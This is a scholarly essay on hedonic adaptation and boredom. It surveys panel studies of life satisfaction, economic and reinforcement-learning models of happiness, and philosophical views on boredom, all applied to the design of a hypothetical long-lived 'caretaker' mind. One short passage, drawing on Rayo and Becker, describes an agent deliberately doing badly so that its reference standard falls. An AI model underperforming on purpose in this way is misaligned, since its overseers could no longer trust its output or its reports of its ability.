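Panel studies survey the same people every year, so they can show how satisfied someone was before and after an event. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of a German panel (1984–2003, according to VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events*) to examine six events. They could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Men showed little sign of adapting to the sixth event, unemployment.

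"Could not reject" is weaker than it sounds, because noisy data can obscure a small lasting effect. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review from about the same time, lists divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability among the events that change well-being permanently. Nobody disputes the effect of unemployment. In the studies that Replication Index reviews, satisfaction stays low for as long as people are out of work and recovers when they find a job. Early studies suggested that this recovery was incomplete, but better-controlled ones did not confirm this.

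The recovery is evidence against the hedonic treadmill. If an unemployed woman's reference point had fallen to match her situation, an ordinary job would make her more satisfied, for a while, than colleagues who had never lost theirs. Replication Index reports no such temporary rise. Her satisfaction seems to depend on whether she has work and an income now, not on how this year compares with last year.

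Some apparent adaptation comes from choosing the wrong starting point. Several studies found that people are no more satisfied a few years after their wedding than before it. But many German couples live together for years before they marry, so the "before" measurement often came from people who already lived with their partner. Anke Zimmermann and Richard Easterlin separated the effect of moving in together from that of marrying. Satisfaction rose when single people moved in with a partner, rose again around the wedding, and then fell back to where it had been when they lived together unmarried, which was still higher than when they were single.

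Replication Index's own figures from the German panel suggest how much of a loss fades. People who had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 rated their lives at 7.27 out of 10 on average. Those who had a partner in 2012 but not in 2016 were at 6.36. Those who had a partner in 2008 but not in 2012 or 2016 were at 6.71, almost the same as people who had no partner in any of the three years. If the groups were otherwise alike, losing a partner lowers life satisfaction by about 0.9 points, and a little over a third of that comes back with time. The rest would come back only with a new partner. People who were single in 2008 but had found a partner by 2016 were at 7.3. But the groups may well differ in other ways, since cheerful people probably find it easier to attract and keep a partner.

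People adapt less to disability than the 1978 study led readers to expect. Richard Lucas found in a German and a British panel that life satisfaction dropped by a moderate to large amount after people became disabled and hardly recovered. But many of his participants were old and in worsening health, so they faced a series of new losses rather than a single one they could adapt to. A study by Kathleen Bogart avoids part of this problem. She found that people born with a disability that limits movement were more satisfied than people who acquired one later, and that how long ago they had acquired it made little difference. Replication Index suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while the others have to give up an idea they already had.

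How people feel from moment to moment can differ from how satisfied they are with their lives. Graham and Oswald cite a study in which patients who needed regular dialysis recorded their mood during the day and were no less happy than healthy people, which healthy people did not expect. So a person can be in a good mood most of the time and still judge, when asked, that her life is going worse than it should. These patients would be above a floor set for feelings but might be below one set for life satisfaction.

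Housing shows the difference between the two kinds of judgment even more clearly. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received simple prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. They became more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. Germans who moved to a better home followed much the same pattern. According to Replication Index, this is because a sound roof is still worth having after two years, but people no longer think of it when they judge their lives as a whole. The caretaker might likewise stop mentioning its clear water and still be glad of it whenever it looked.

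Averages hide large differences between people. The economist Johnston and his colleagues studied ten kinds of misfortune in 17 years of panel data and found that people varied widely in how hard an event hit them and how quickly they recovered. Good health in childhood was the best predictor of resilience. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* reports clearer recovery after events that people had no part in causing than after a divorce or the loss of a job. UTS's *New study examines impact of major life events on wellbeing* describes a study of 18 events in the lives of 14,000 Australians between 2002 and 2016. The study's lead author, Nathan Kettlewell, told Medical Xpress (2020) that well-being can recover, in time, from even the worst circumstances, though the German figures suggest that it often doesn't until the circumstances change.

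The feelings that come with a change, such as the excitement of a wedding or the first shock of a separation, fade most reliably. A situation keeps its effect if it produces good or bad experiences every day, as having a partner or being out of work does. This suggests that a friend would be a better gift for the caretaker than a nicer view.

All of this evidence covers a few decades at most, so an effect that looks permanent could still be fading slowly. Suppose the satisfaction of having a partner faded by a tenth of one percent a year. After twenty years it would have lost 2 percent, far too little for any of these studies to detect. It would lose half in about 700 years, and almost nothing would be left long before the caretaker's 100,000th year. A designer can use human data to learn which pleasures fade quickly, but not to identify any that would last a million years.

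### Is adaptation a harm?

Nobody feels adaptation happening, so it cannot be a harm in the way that a toothache is. If adaptation harms the caretaker, it does so by depriving the caretaker of pleasure it would otherwise have had. In the model, a caretaker that never adapted would get 3.65 billion units of feeling from a permanent gain of 10 over its million years, while one that adapts gets 100. A hedonist who wants minds to be as happy as possible has to regard this as an enormous loss. Someone with a suffering-focused view need not object, because a pleasure that fades to nothing leaves the caretaker at neutral, without suffering.

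A floor at hedonic zero doesn't forbid such fading either, but it can still be broken indirectly. Suppose the caretaker's guardians give it a century of excellent conditions and then restore its ordinary ones, which it had always found neutral. Its reference point has risen in the meantime, so it feels a loss, and its feelings drop below zero although its conditions are no worse than when it was made. Guardians who had promised a floor for feelings would have to be careful about temporary improvements, or withdraw them slowly. If they took away 10 units at 0.01 a day, which would take less than three years, the caretaker's feeling would never fall below −0.1.

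But adaptation also helps the unlucky. A permanent loss of 10 causes an adapting caretaker 100 units of bad feeling in total. Without adaptation, the caretaker would feel −10 on every one of 365 million days. Graham and Oswald describe human recovery as drawing on a reserve they call hedonic capital, which may include friends, health, self-esteem and meaningful work. People use up some of it to soften a blow and have to rebuild it afterwards, and those with little of it recover more slowly. Graham and Oswald want to explain why evolution would have produced minds that recover, but their idea is also a warning for designers, because a mind that depends on a reserve could exhaust it if blows came too quickly.

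Removing adaptation could therefore mean several things. The table shows where the caretaker's feeling ends up in the long run under each design, if it starts at neutral.

| The caretaker adapts | Permanent gain of 10 | Permanent loss of 10 | Loss of 10, repaired after a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| to gains and losses | Fades to 0 | Fades to 0 | Fades to 0, jumps to +10 at the repair, fades again |
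| to neither | +10 for good | −10 for good | −10 until the repair, then 0 |
| only to losses | +10 for good | Fades to 0 | Fades to 0, then +10 for good |
| only to gains | Fades to 0 | −10 for good | −10 until the repair, then 0 |

Removing adaptation altogether would be wonderful for the caretaker if its circumstances were good and stayed good, but any lasting misfortune would mean a million years of misery at full strength. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering should therefore prefer ordinary adaptation. Nobody has a reason to want a mind that adapts only to gains, although people who stop noticing their salary but never get used to living without one are close to having one.

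A mind that adapted only to losses would keep every pleasure and let every sorrow pass, but its reference point could only go down. After one terrible year it would find ordinary conditions delightful for ever, because it would always compare them with the worst it had known. A designer could then follow Brickman and Campbell's advice about unhappy childhoods and secure a million happy years by making the first one dreadful. The caretaker's happiness would also be a poor guide to its present situation. It could lose half of what it had and still be happy, as long as its conditions remained better than in its worst year.

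Another objection applies to any design in which grief fades, including the human one. If the caretaker lost its only companion and stopped grieving after three weeks, a hedonist would say it had recovered, but an objective list theorist would object that it was still alone. Fading grief would also make the caretaker easier to neglect, because it would soon stop complaining. Yet grieving at full strength for a million years would not bring the companion back, and it is hard to believe that it would make the caretaker better off.

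## What boredom and adaptation do for a mind

Adaptation uses up pleasure and boredom hurts, but both are so common in people that they probably did something useful for our ancestors. A designer who leaves them out of the caretaker without knowing what they did may get a caretaker that feels better but works worse, and the damage could take centuries to show.

### A gauge with a limited range

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2005), treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. In their example, a hunter-gatherer collecting fruit can see which trees are bearing today and where the dangers are. Natural selection could not have built this knowledge into her, so an inherited instruction such as "climb the tallest tree" would serve her badly. She does better with an inherited rule that turns the amount of fruit she brings home into a feeling, because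 she can then choose whichever plan she expects to leave her happiest. Rayo and Becker ask which rule would lead her to bring home the most fruit.

The agent in Rayo and Becker's model has a maximum and a minimum level of happiness, which they label 1 and 0. If she expects almost the same happiness from two plans, she can't tell them apart and picks one at random. The best rule for assigning happiness therefore makes the best plan feel as different as possible from slightly worse ones.

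Suppose her best plan brings in 10 baskets on average and her second-best brings in 9, and luck typically moves the result by 2 baskets either way (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2). If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 baskets, the better plan would give her only 0.001 more happiness on average, and she would probably not notice. Now suppose her happiness is 1 if she brings home at least 10 baskets and 0 otherwise. The best plan gives her a 50 percent chance of being happy and the second-best a 31 percent chance, so the difference in expected happiness is 0.19, almost 200 times as large. But the jump from 0 to 1 has to be in the right place. If it were at 2 baskets, both plans would nearly always succeed, and if it were at 20, both would nearly always fail.

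Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best possible rule. She should be fully happy with any result that is more likely under the best plan than under a slightly worse one, and not happy with any other result. As her perception gets finer, the ideal place for the jump approaches her reference point, which is the average result of her best plan.

The reference point has to move when her opportunities change. After a wet spring, her best plan might bring in 30 baskets. If her happiness still jumped at 10, almost any plan would make her happy and she could no longer tell good plans from bad ones. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil, which opens in the dark so that the eye can still distinguish shades. In their simplest case, conditions drift at random and her last result is the best forecast of the next, so she is happy only if she does at least as well as last time. In other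 cases, the reference point is a weighted average of many past results, and she adapts more slowly.

Her neighbours share her weather, so their harvests matter too. If everyone had a poor day, her own poor harvest is weak evidence about her plan, so the best rule compares her harvest with theirs. Rayo and Becker also deduce that she should get used to her neighbours' success. A neighbour who has always been richer should bother her less than one who has just overtaken her.

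Once she always chooses the best plan, only luck determines whether she is happy. Her average happiness stays the same, however rich the forest becomes. A caretaker built this way could spend a million years improving its habitat without becoming any happier.

Such a sharp jump is an extreme case. If strong feelings use up the body's energy, a smoother rule does better. In one version, the best rule is that feeling equals outcome minus reference point, plus a constant, which is the treadmill formula with an adjustable baseline. The constant is whatever level of feeling is healthiest for the body or uses the least energy, and that level need not be pleasant. The labels 0 and 1 are just as arbitrary. The forager would make the same choices if her feelings ranged from contentment to ecstasy or from agony to relief, as long as the differences between them stayed the same. The model therefore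 explains why feelings should differ and why the standard should move, but it doesn't determine where hedonic zero lies.

It also depends on limits that a designer might relax. Rayo and Becker suppose that a body would need extra energy for stronger feelings or finer perception, but an engineer may face different constraints. A 64-bit number can take about 18 quintillion values, so the caretaker could use a fixed scale that ran from one basket to a billion and still registered a single fruit. Nobody knows, though, whether a feeling can be as finely graded as the number that represents it. If the caretaker could feel only a hundred distinct levels of pleasure, it would still need a scale that moves.

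A mind that understood its own adaptation might also cheat by doing badly on purpose, so that its standard would fall and later results would please it more. Rayo and Becker show that this can be worthwhile if past results weigh heavily enough in the standard and the mind cares about its future happiness. It stops being worthwhile if the standard depends on what was possible and not on what the mind achieved. A caretaker with a million years ahead of it would have plenty of time to discover the trick, so its designers would be wise to base its standard on what was possible.

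All this is a derivation without experimental evidence. Human happiness resembles the ideal rule in some ways, but the lasting dissatisfaction of unemployed people doesn't fit it. Rayo and Becker don't explain why people adapt to some goods more than to others, leaving that question to later work.

### Learners that are never satisfied

Adaptation might help a mind even if its feelings had unlimited range and precision. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, argue that it speeds up learning. They use reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer who wants the agent to find food can reward it for something other than food if it then finds food sooner. Dubey and colleagues built this reward from three parts:

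reward = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − expectation) + *w*₃ × (*r* − aspiration)

Here *r* is the objective reward, such as 1 for food and 0 for an empty square. The expectation is the agent's estimate of how good that action is in that place, and it changes as the agent learns. The designer sets the aspiration level. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ determine how much each part counts.

The agents moved around a 7-by-7 grid with walls, food in one corner, a few poisonous squares, and a few sinkholes that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried over a thousand combinations of weights and aspirations and kept the best agent of each type. The table shows the average objective reward these agents collected.

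| World | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal sends the agent to a random square (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

A simpler world, a row of four squares with food at the far end, shows why aspiration helps. With an aspiration of 0.95, the agent gets −0.95 on an empty square, so its estimate for that square drops below zero. Its estimates for unvisited squares are still zero, so it moves on until it reaches the food. There it gets 0.05 per step, so it stays. An agent with only the objective reward gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one and finds the food by chance.

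Low rewards also help when the food moves. After many meals, the agent with only the objective reward may value the food square at up to 100, because it counts all the meals it expects there. When the food disappears, the agent needs many steps without food to unlearn this. The agent with an aspiration values the square at no more than about 5 and loses almost a full point on each empty visit, so it soon leaves. Adding the expectation lowers the value to about 1, and the agent leaves even sooner.

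Dubey and colleagues connect this with happiness by assuming that the reward an agent receives after each action is its happiness at that moment. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that it blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it. On that assumption, the best learners are often unhappy. Lifetime totals can be calculated from the published averages, ignoring the weights, which only rescale them. In the first world, the best agent with only an aspiration collected 2,097 units in 2,500 steps, but its aspiration of 0.9 per step subtracted 2,250, leaving a total of −153. The agent with only the objective reward got +1,322. In the world where food moves, the aspiring agent collected more than three times as much as the other, but its total was −1,831 against +840. In the world with random restarts, the best aspiration was only 0.05, and the totals were +147 for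 the aspiring agent and +383 for the other. The faster learner was therefore less happy in all three worlds, though its total was negative in only two.

The scheme failed in several ways. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find and each meal sent the agent back to the start, the aspiring agent began to avoid the food. It had visited the starting squares so often that it assigned them a very low value, and eating meant returning to them. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Adding the expectation fixed this, because an agent that expects little from a square stops lowering that square's value. In the same simplified world, lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life also worked.

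Dubey and colleagues then gave the agents ten slot machines with nearly equal payouts. The agents won about 4,790 units in 5,000 pulls with or without an aspiration. But agents with an aspiration of 3.5 were dissatisfied, because the average payout was just under 1, about 2.5 below their aspiration.

When the payouts drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration by 0.005 at every step. The agent that did this won 7 percent more than the agent with only the objective reward, but its internal reward kept falling. If the caretaker followed the same rule and took one step a day, its aspiration would rise by 1.8 million over its million years. Dubey and colleagues recommend the strategy only for the length of their experiment.

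These agents are also very simple. On the small grid, an agent stores only a table of 245 numbers, one for each of five actions on each of 49 squares, and it has no map and can't plan. On machines with clearly different payouts that didn't change, a standard algorithm that tracks how uncertain it is about each machine won 4,876 units, while the best agent with an aspiration won 4,796. The standard algorithm did worse when the payouts suddenly changed, which it wasn't designed to handle. So the simulations show that adaptation and unmet aspirations help a learner that would otherwise explore at random. A caretaker with a good map of its habitat might gain much less from them. The simulations also aren't evidence of suffering, because few people would think that a table of 245 numbers feels anything when one of the numbers falls.

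*Exploration Through Introspection*, a short workshop paper by Petrowski and Gašić (2026), added "pain" to the same reward function. The agent estimates the probability that it is in pain, multiplies this by a weight, and subtracts the result from its reward. In an agent with "normal pain", bad outcomes raise the estimate and good ones lower it. In one with "chronic pain", bad outcomes are equally likely whether or not it is in pain, so its estimate stays at about 0.78 whatever happens.

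Petrowski and Gašić tested agents in a world where the food moved. Among agents whose reward combined objective reward and expectation, the best with chronic pain collected an average of 4,214.6 meals in 5,000 steps, and the best with normal pain collected 3,814.0. The worst performers in this group also had chronic pain. Among agents with no expectation or aspiration, the scores were 4,143 with chronic pain, 3,102 with normal pain and 1,587 with none. Yet the agent with chronic pain had negative total well-being over its life. Its momentary well-being rose only to about zero, and only while it was eating, which Petrowski and Gašić compare to the relief an addict gets from a drug. Where the food stayed put, agents with chronic pain and normal pain scored almost the same.

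Unchanging pain does not in itself make a mind perform better. It subtracts a constant from every reward, and Petrowski and Gašić note that this works much like a fixed aspiration. If a designer added the constant back to every reward and raised the agent's starting estimates to match, the agent would make exactly the same choices without any negative rewards.

### A mind with nothing left to learn

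Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object to equating happiness with reward for a similar reason. Adding 5 to every reward would make an agent much happier by that definition, although its problem and its best choices would be the same as before. They identify reward with pleasure and define happiness as prediction error, the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected:

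happiness = *r* + γ × new estimate − old estimate

The estimates cover all future reward, with distant rewards counting for less because of the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Good news therefore brings happiness before any reward arrives, and bad news can spoil a pleasure. In one of the paper's examples, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just before the crew announce that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her prospects are now far worse, so overall she is unhappy. If she had been sure from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and the drink would make her happy.

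Suppose clear water gives the caretaker a reward of 1 every day and γ is 0.99. The correct estimate of all future reward is then 100. On the first day, before it has learned to expect anything, its happiness is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned the correct estimate, its happiness is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, and it stays at 0 as long as the water stays clear. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. A correct estimate is the average of everything that could happen, so good and bad surprises cancel out. If chance plays no part in the agent's world, there are no surprises and its happiness is zero at every moment.

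This result matters for a mind that lasts a million years, because such a mind might well learn its world completely. Rayo and Becker reach nearly the same conclusion from different assumptions. Once their forager has mastered her task, only luck can please or disappoint her. A caretaker that knew a paradise perfectly would have the same expected happiness as one that knew a prison perfectly. That is a good reason to doubt that happiness in this sense is all that matters for welfare. The caretaker in paradise would still have its daily pleasure, so whether it was above the floor would depend on whether the floor was defined by pleasure or by surprise.

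Pain makes the choice more pressing. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) also treats joy and distress as prediction errors, but regards pain as a hardwired signal whose meaning doesn't change. On his theory, a caretaker that had known for centuries exactly how much its injury would hurt might no longer feel distress about it but would still be in pain. A welfare floor that covered only emotions would leave out this pain.

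An agent with an expected happiness of zero can also have many bad days. If zero in the formula is hedonic zero, even a caretaker with perfect knowledge would drop below it whenever it had bad luck. An agent that knows the best way to act but sometimes does something else, perhaps to explore, can expect at most zero and usually less. One example is a caretaker that measures itself against perfect maintenance while trying new methods.

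If designers made the caretaker too pessimistic, so that the world would always be better than it expected, it might still not be happy. Daswani and Leike give the example of an agent that can stay where it is and get nothing, or lose 1 by moving to a place where it gets 2 at every step. If it is too pessimistic, it never moves and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly more optimistic agent is unhappy for one step and then happy until it has learned what to expect.

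The evidence for the theory is weak. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and rated their happiness every few rounds. Their formula correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, while a simple total of rewards correlated at 0.59. They call the result inconclusive because players expected to win almost nothing on average, so reward and surprise were nearly the same. Unemployment's lasting effect on satisfaction also counts against treating satisfaction as prediction error, since being out of work is no longer a surprise after two years. The result about expected happiness is mathematically certain, and a designer could build a mind for which it was true, but it is doubtful as a description of people.

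### Boredom as a signal to move on

While people pursue a goal, their emotions reflect how it is going, and these emotions fade with time even if the goal was important. Bench and Lench propose that people become bored as this adaptation brings their feelings close to neutral, and that boredom prompts them to look for a new goal. After a honeymoon, for example, the couple's happiness fades, they get bored of lounging around with only one person to talk to, and they go back to work. On this view, a caretaker that adapted but never got bored might lose interest in its work without looking for anything else.

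Unlike anger, boredom needs no obstacle and no definite goal. A driver stuck in a traffic jam is angry at first because the jam is keeping her from her destination. After an hour her anger has faded and she is bored, so when she passes the accident that caused the jam, she stares at it because it is different, even though it is unpleasant. Bench and Lench think this readiness to accept something unpleasant can be useful, since someone has to cross a dangerous river to find out what is on the other side.

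They presented this as a proposal and had little evidence for it. In one experiment they describe, people did a boring task and then chose between a questionnaire about everyday events, such as how often they ate breakfast, and a film that would cause intense negative emotions. Only a small share chose the film, and those who did had received less stimulation beforehand.

In *The bright side of boredom*, Elpidorou (2014) sees boredom more favorably, as a signal that we aren't doing what we want to be doing and a motivation to pursue something we care about more. Without it, he argues, we would stay trapped in unfulfilling situations and miss much that is rewarding. To end boredom, a new activity has to seem satisfying and fit our plans.

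This may be true of what ends boredom, but it is less convincing about what people do while they are bored. People who stare at accidents or give themselves electric shocks in a dull laboratory are not pursuing their deepest projects. Their behaviour better fits Bench and Lench's view that boredom pushes people to do something new without directing them to anything in particular. That kind of boredom would also be riskier in a caretaker, which might break a pump just to have something new to repair.

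Elpidorou also says that boredom is valuable as a passing state. Researchers associate harms such as depression, problem gambling and drug abuse with boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to become bored. If the caretaker's habitat offered nothing better to do, the caretaker's boredom would persist and be unpleasant without being useful.

Other theories explain boredom by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022) mentions the idea that boredom indicates when this cost is rising. The caretaker gives up little by checking the water if everything else in the habitat is equally dull, but a lot if there is a library it hasn't read. This would explain why the forbidden Lego puzzle left people more bored than an empty room did. The idea can't be the whole explanation,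 though, because bored people often switch to something they value even less.

### A choice between two buttons

Seiler and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly people avoid monotony. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons on a screen. One button always showed the same picture of an everyday object, and the other showed a picture drawn from a set of 449. In another version, participants heard words instead, either the same one every time or one of 300. The choices carried no rewards or penalties, and the instructions didn't mention boredom.

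Within a few dozen choices, people were avoiding the monotonous button about 80 percent of the time. Among the 201 participants who took the laboratory version and rated their boredom before and after, the average rating rose from 35 to 91 percent of the scale. Choosing the more varied button did not prevent this, since clicking to see pictures of everyday objects is dull with either button.

Some of the 80 percent reflects habits such as preferring one side of the screen. After correcting for these, Seiler and colleagues still found a clear preference for variety, though it was weaker among people who took part online. In one group of 53 people, those who reported more boredom also avoided monotony more, but the correlation was modest (0.32), and most of the variation in people's choices had other sources.

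Curiosity could also make people prefer the varied button. To distinguish curiosity from boredom, Seiler and colleagues asked participants how happy and how aroused they felt during the task, and how they would feel if they were bored or curious. Participants rated both the task and imagined boredom as unpleasant and low in arousal, and imagined curiosity as pleasant and high in arousal. This suggests that they were mainly bored, though they could still have felt some curiosity about the next picture.

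The most useful finding for a designer is that the same difference in variety matters more when one option is completely monotonous. Seiler and colleagues measured variety by entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next picture. If a button always shows the same picture, the entropy is 0. With 8 equally likely pictures it is 3, and with 64 it is 6. People preferred variety much more strongly when choosing between 8 pictures and 1 than between 64 and 8, even though the difference in entropy is 3 in both cases.

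This happened because each round had only 100 choices, so nobody saw the full variety of the larger set. When Seiler and colleagues calculated entropy from the pictures each person had actually seen, the results from small and large sets agreed well. A model that used this experienced entropy and each person's habits predicted up to 77 percent of choices. This means that variety would relieve the caretaker's boredom only if the caretaker encountered it, so even a habitat with a million species would be monotonous if the caretaker spent every day at the same pump.

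### Push, pull and the trap of noise

Seiler and colleagues describe boredom as a push away from situations with little information, in no particular direction, and curiosity as a pull toward something specific. The caretaker might leave a dull pump because it is bored or because it wants to find out what lives in the pond. To be curious about the pond, it must already suspect that there is something worth knowing there, but boredom can get it moving even when nothing in view attracts it. This is the best functional argument for keeping boredom, though it is unpleasant, because some of the most important discoveries may be in places that look empty.

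Programmers can get much the same behaviour from an aspiration or a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for something new. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, an aspiration lowers the value of familiar squares, while a novelty bonus raises the value of unfamiliar ones. An agent that chooses the square with the highest value goes to the same square in both cases. The difference would matter to a mind that felt the aspiration as discomfort and the novelty bonus as interest.

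A simple novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere. If the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, the first visit to a pond earns 1, the hundredth earns 0.1, and after a million years of daily visits the bonus is about 0.00005. But counting works poorly in a rich world, where no two views of the pond are alike, so every view would count as new. Programmers can instead have the agent predict what it will see next and reward it for being wrong, so that it goes wherever it still has something to learn.

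Random noise defeats this design. Suppose the caretaker gets such a bonus and someone leaves a screen showing random static in the habitat. At first the pumps, the plants and the static are all hard to predict, so they all earn a bonus. As the caretaker learns how the pumps and plants behave, its prediction errors shrink and it stops earning a bonus for watching them. But no amount of watching helps it predict the next frame of static, so eventually only the static earns a bonus, and the caretaker stays in front of the screen while the filters clog. AI researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The exact pattern of ripples on the pond would have the same effect.

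People don't usually get trapped like this because static soon bores them. Static has more entropy than any film, so entropy is a limited measure of what holds people's interest. The pictures in Seiler and colleagues' experiment showed recognisable objects, so they had meaning as well as variety, while static has variety without meaning.

A better bonus rewards the agent for improving its predictions. Dubey and colleagues mention curiosity methods like this that depend on how prediction errors change over time. If the caretaker's error about a pump falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in a week, the caretaker earns 0.4. If its error about the static is still 0.5 after a week, it earns nothing and has no reason to stay. Such an agent leaves both what it has mastered and what it can't learn, much as a bored person would. However, Dubey and colleagues warn that curious agents can waste time on unimportant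 parts of the world when ordinary rewards would have led them to something better.

Over a very long life, a bonus for learning runs out. The total improvement in predicting a pump equals the initial error minus the final error, so if the error starts at 0.5 and the pump never changes, the caretaker can receive a total bonus of at most 0.5 from it, however long it lives. Once the bonus runs out, nothing would draw the caretaker back to the pump, even though a part might one day fail. Designers could add a second bonus that grows with the time since the caretaker last looked. After a few decades, this would send the caretaker to a neglected corner of the habitat, even if it had never found anything interesting there.

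## Whether the drive toward novelty is valuable in itself

Suppose the designers give the caretaker a bonus for learning and another for visiting neglected places, and it then explores its habitat as thoroughly as a bored mind would. Anyone who valued boredom only for its usefulness should now agree to delete it, because the bonuses produce the same exploration without the pain. But some people defend boredom because they think it makes a mind aware of something true about its situation, and others because they think a steady supply of new things makes a life better in itself.

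These defences imply different designs. If boredom matters as a form of awareness, the caretaker should be able to feel bored, even if its habitat is so good that it seldom does. If novelty matters in itself, the caretaker needs new things, and boredom is only one way to get it to look for them.

### Boredom as a kind of perception

*The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that an endless life would become unbearable. Williams holds that boredom can be a form of awareness and not just a tiresome side effect. It can be a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of one's relation to one's surroundings. Removing an immortal person's boredom would then leave the person's circumstances unchanged and make the person less aware of them.

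The argument works best when the surroundings really are poor. Suppose the guardians move the caretaker into a bare white room and it complains of boredom. Like a landlord who numbs his tenants' skin when they complain of the cold, guardians who delete the boredom stop the complaints without improving the room.

How much awareness the caretaker loses depends on what the engineers remove. Williams imagines keeping an immortal man content by taking away whatever would remind him of other times, interests and possibilities, which would leave him knowing less. But engineers might leave every memory intact and mute only the discomfort. The caretaker would then know that its room was bare, remember the pond, and advise other minds to choose the pond. Williams could still say that it fails to appreciate what it knows, like someone who can explain why a joke is funny but never laughs. That may be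 a loss, though a smaller one than ignorance. It is hard to see why a caretaker that can never leave the room should have to feel its bareness for a million years.

Suppose a caretaker is bored in a habitat that has a library, a pond full of life and several good friends. No surroundings are boring in themselves, so being bored can't simply mean noticing that they are dull. According to an article in Philosophy Now, one person may be bored in a waiting room while another sits there happily lost in thought.

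Williams's wording allows for this, since he speaks of a person's relation to the surroundings. But if a poor relation just means not being engaged, then the caretaker learns from boredom only that it isn't engaged, which it almost certainly knows already. Boredom can be informative only if it can be wrong, for instance about whether anything within reach would reward the caretaker's attention. Boredom is wrong about this in the rich habitat. Williams accepts that this happens, since he says that being bored can be a sign of not noticing or appreciating enough, just as not being bored can be.

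Boredom is a fallible signal, and its reliability depends on the habitat. Suppose the caretaker gets bored on 80 percent of the days that offer nothing worthwhile and on 20 percent of the days that offer something. In a poor habitat, where nine days in ten are empty, 97 percent of its bored days are empty. In a rich habitat, where one day in ten is empty, only 31 percent are. Boredom therefore becomes a less reliable sign of an empty day as the guardians improve the habitat, though it may still be the only warning on the few days that are empty.

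### Which things should bore a mind

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends novelty for its own sake. He ranks boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most to the future. He thinks a future lacking even one of them would lose most of its expected value, and that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved all three.

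He includes boredom because aliens with no taste for novelty might find the most exciting video game level ever made and replay it for as long as their civilisation lasted, perhaps leaving unconscious machines to search for a better one. They would enjoy it every time, but by our standards the repetition would add almost no value.

Losing one quality out of three can remove most of the value only if the value of each depends on the others. If each contributed 10 points and the points were added, a future without novelty would keep 20 of its 30 points. If the points were multiplied, its value would fall from 1,000 to zero. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since a pleasure that nobody feels benefits nobody. For novelty, multiplying would imply that repeating a good experience adds very little.

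Suppose the caretaker lives its best day again and again, and each repetition feels as good as the first but counts for less. The second counts as half a day, the third as a third of a day, and so on. After a million years, or 365 million repetitions, the total is worth about 20 best days. A hedonist would count every repetition in full, because the days feel no worse. Much of the disagreement over Yudkowsky's view is about whether to apply a discount like this.

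Yudkowsky thinks minds should get bored with some kinds of repetition but not all. Breathing, cell division and the switching of transistors are too simple to vary much, and more interesting activities depend on them. Thinking and caring about other minds are also constant, but they leave room for endless variety and are part of who we are. Someone who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence might decide to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board. We should get bored with activities between these two kinds, such as replaying one level of Super Mario Brothers. Yudkowsky counts an activity as new if the mind can still learn something from it, so slightly changing the colour of the pixels shouldn't make it a new game.

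Yudkowsky illustrates boredom at the wrong level with a conscious chess program. Every game seems new to the program until it gains access to its own code and watches itself run the same evaluation and sorting routines at every move. After that, all its games seem alike. A long-lived mind that could inspect itself might have the same problem. Yudkowsky suggests that it could exempt its basic workings from boredom, or perhaps stop perceiving them. Williams would be suspicious of the second remedy because it prevents boredom by making the mind less aware.

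Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not have anything like boredom, even though it has to explore to find the best way of getting what it wants. He imagines a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some of its resources looking for better methods and otherwise repeat the best one it had found. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less and make more paperclips.

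Suppose a paperclip maximizer makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has to stop production for a day to look for a better method. The search is worthwhile if the expected gain in daily output, multiplied by the number of days left, is more than 1,000. With a million years left, an expected gain of three millionths of a paperclip a day is enough, so the machine might explore for a very long time. But once it expected too little gain from any new idea, it would never try anything new again and would have no reason to mind. Yudkowsky thinks people are different. Evolution may have given us a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but we now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

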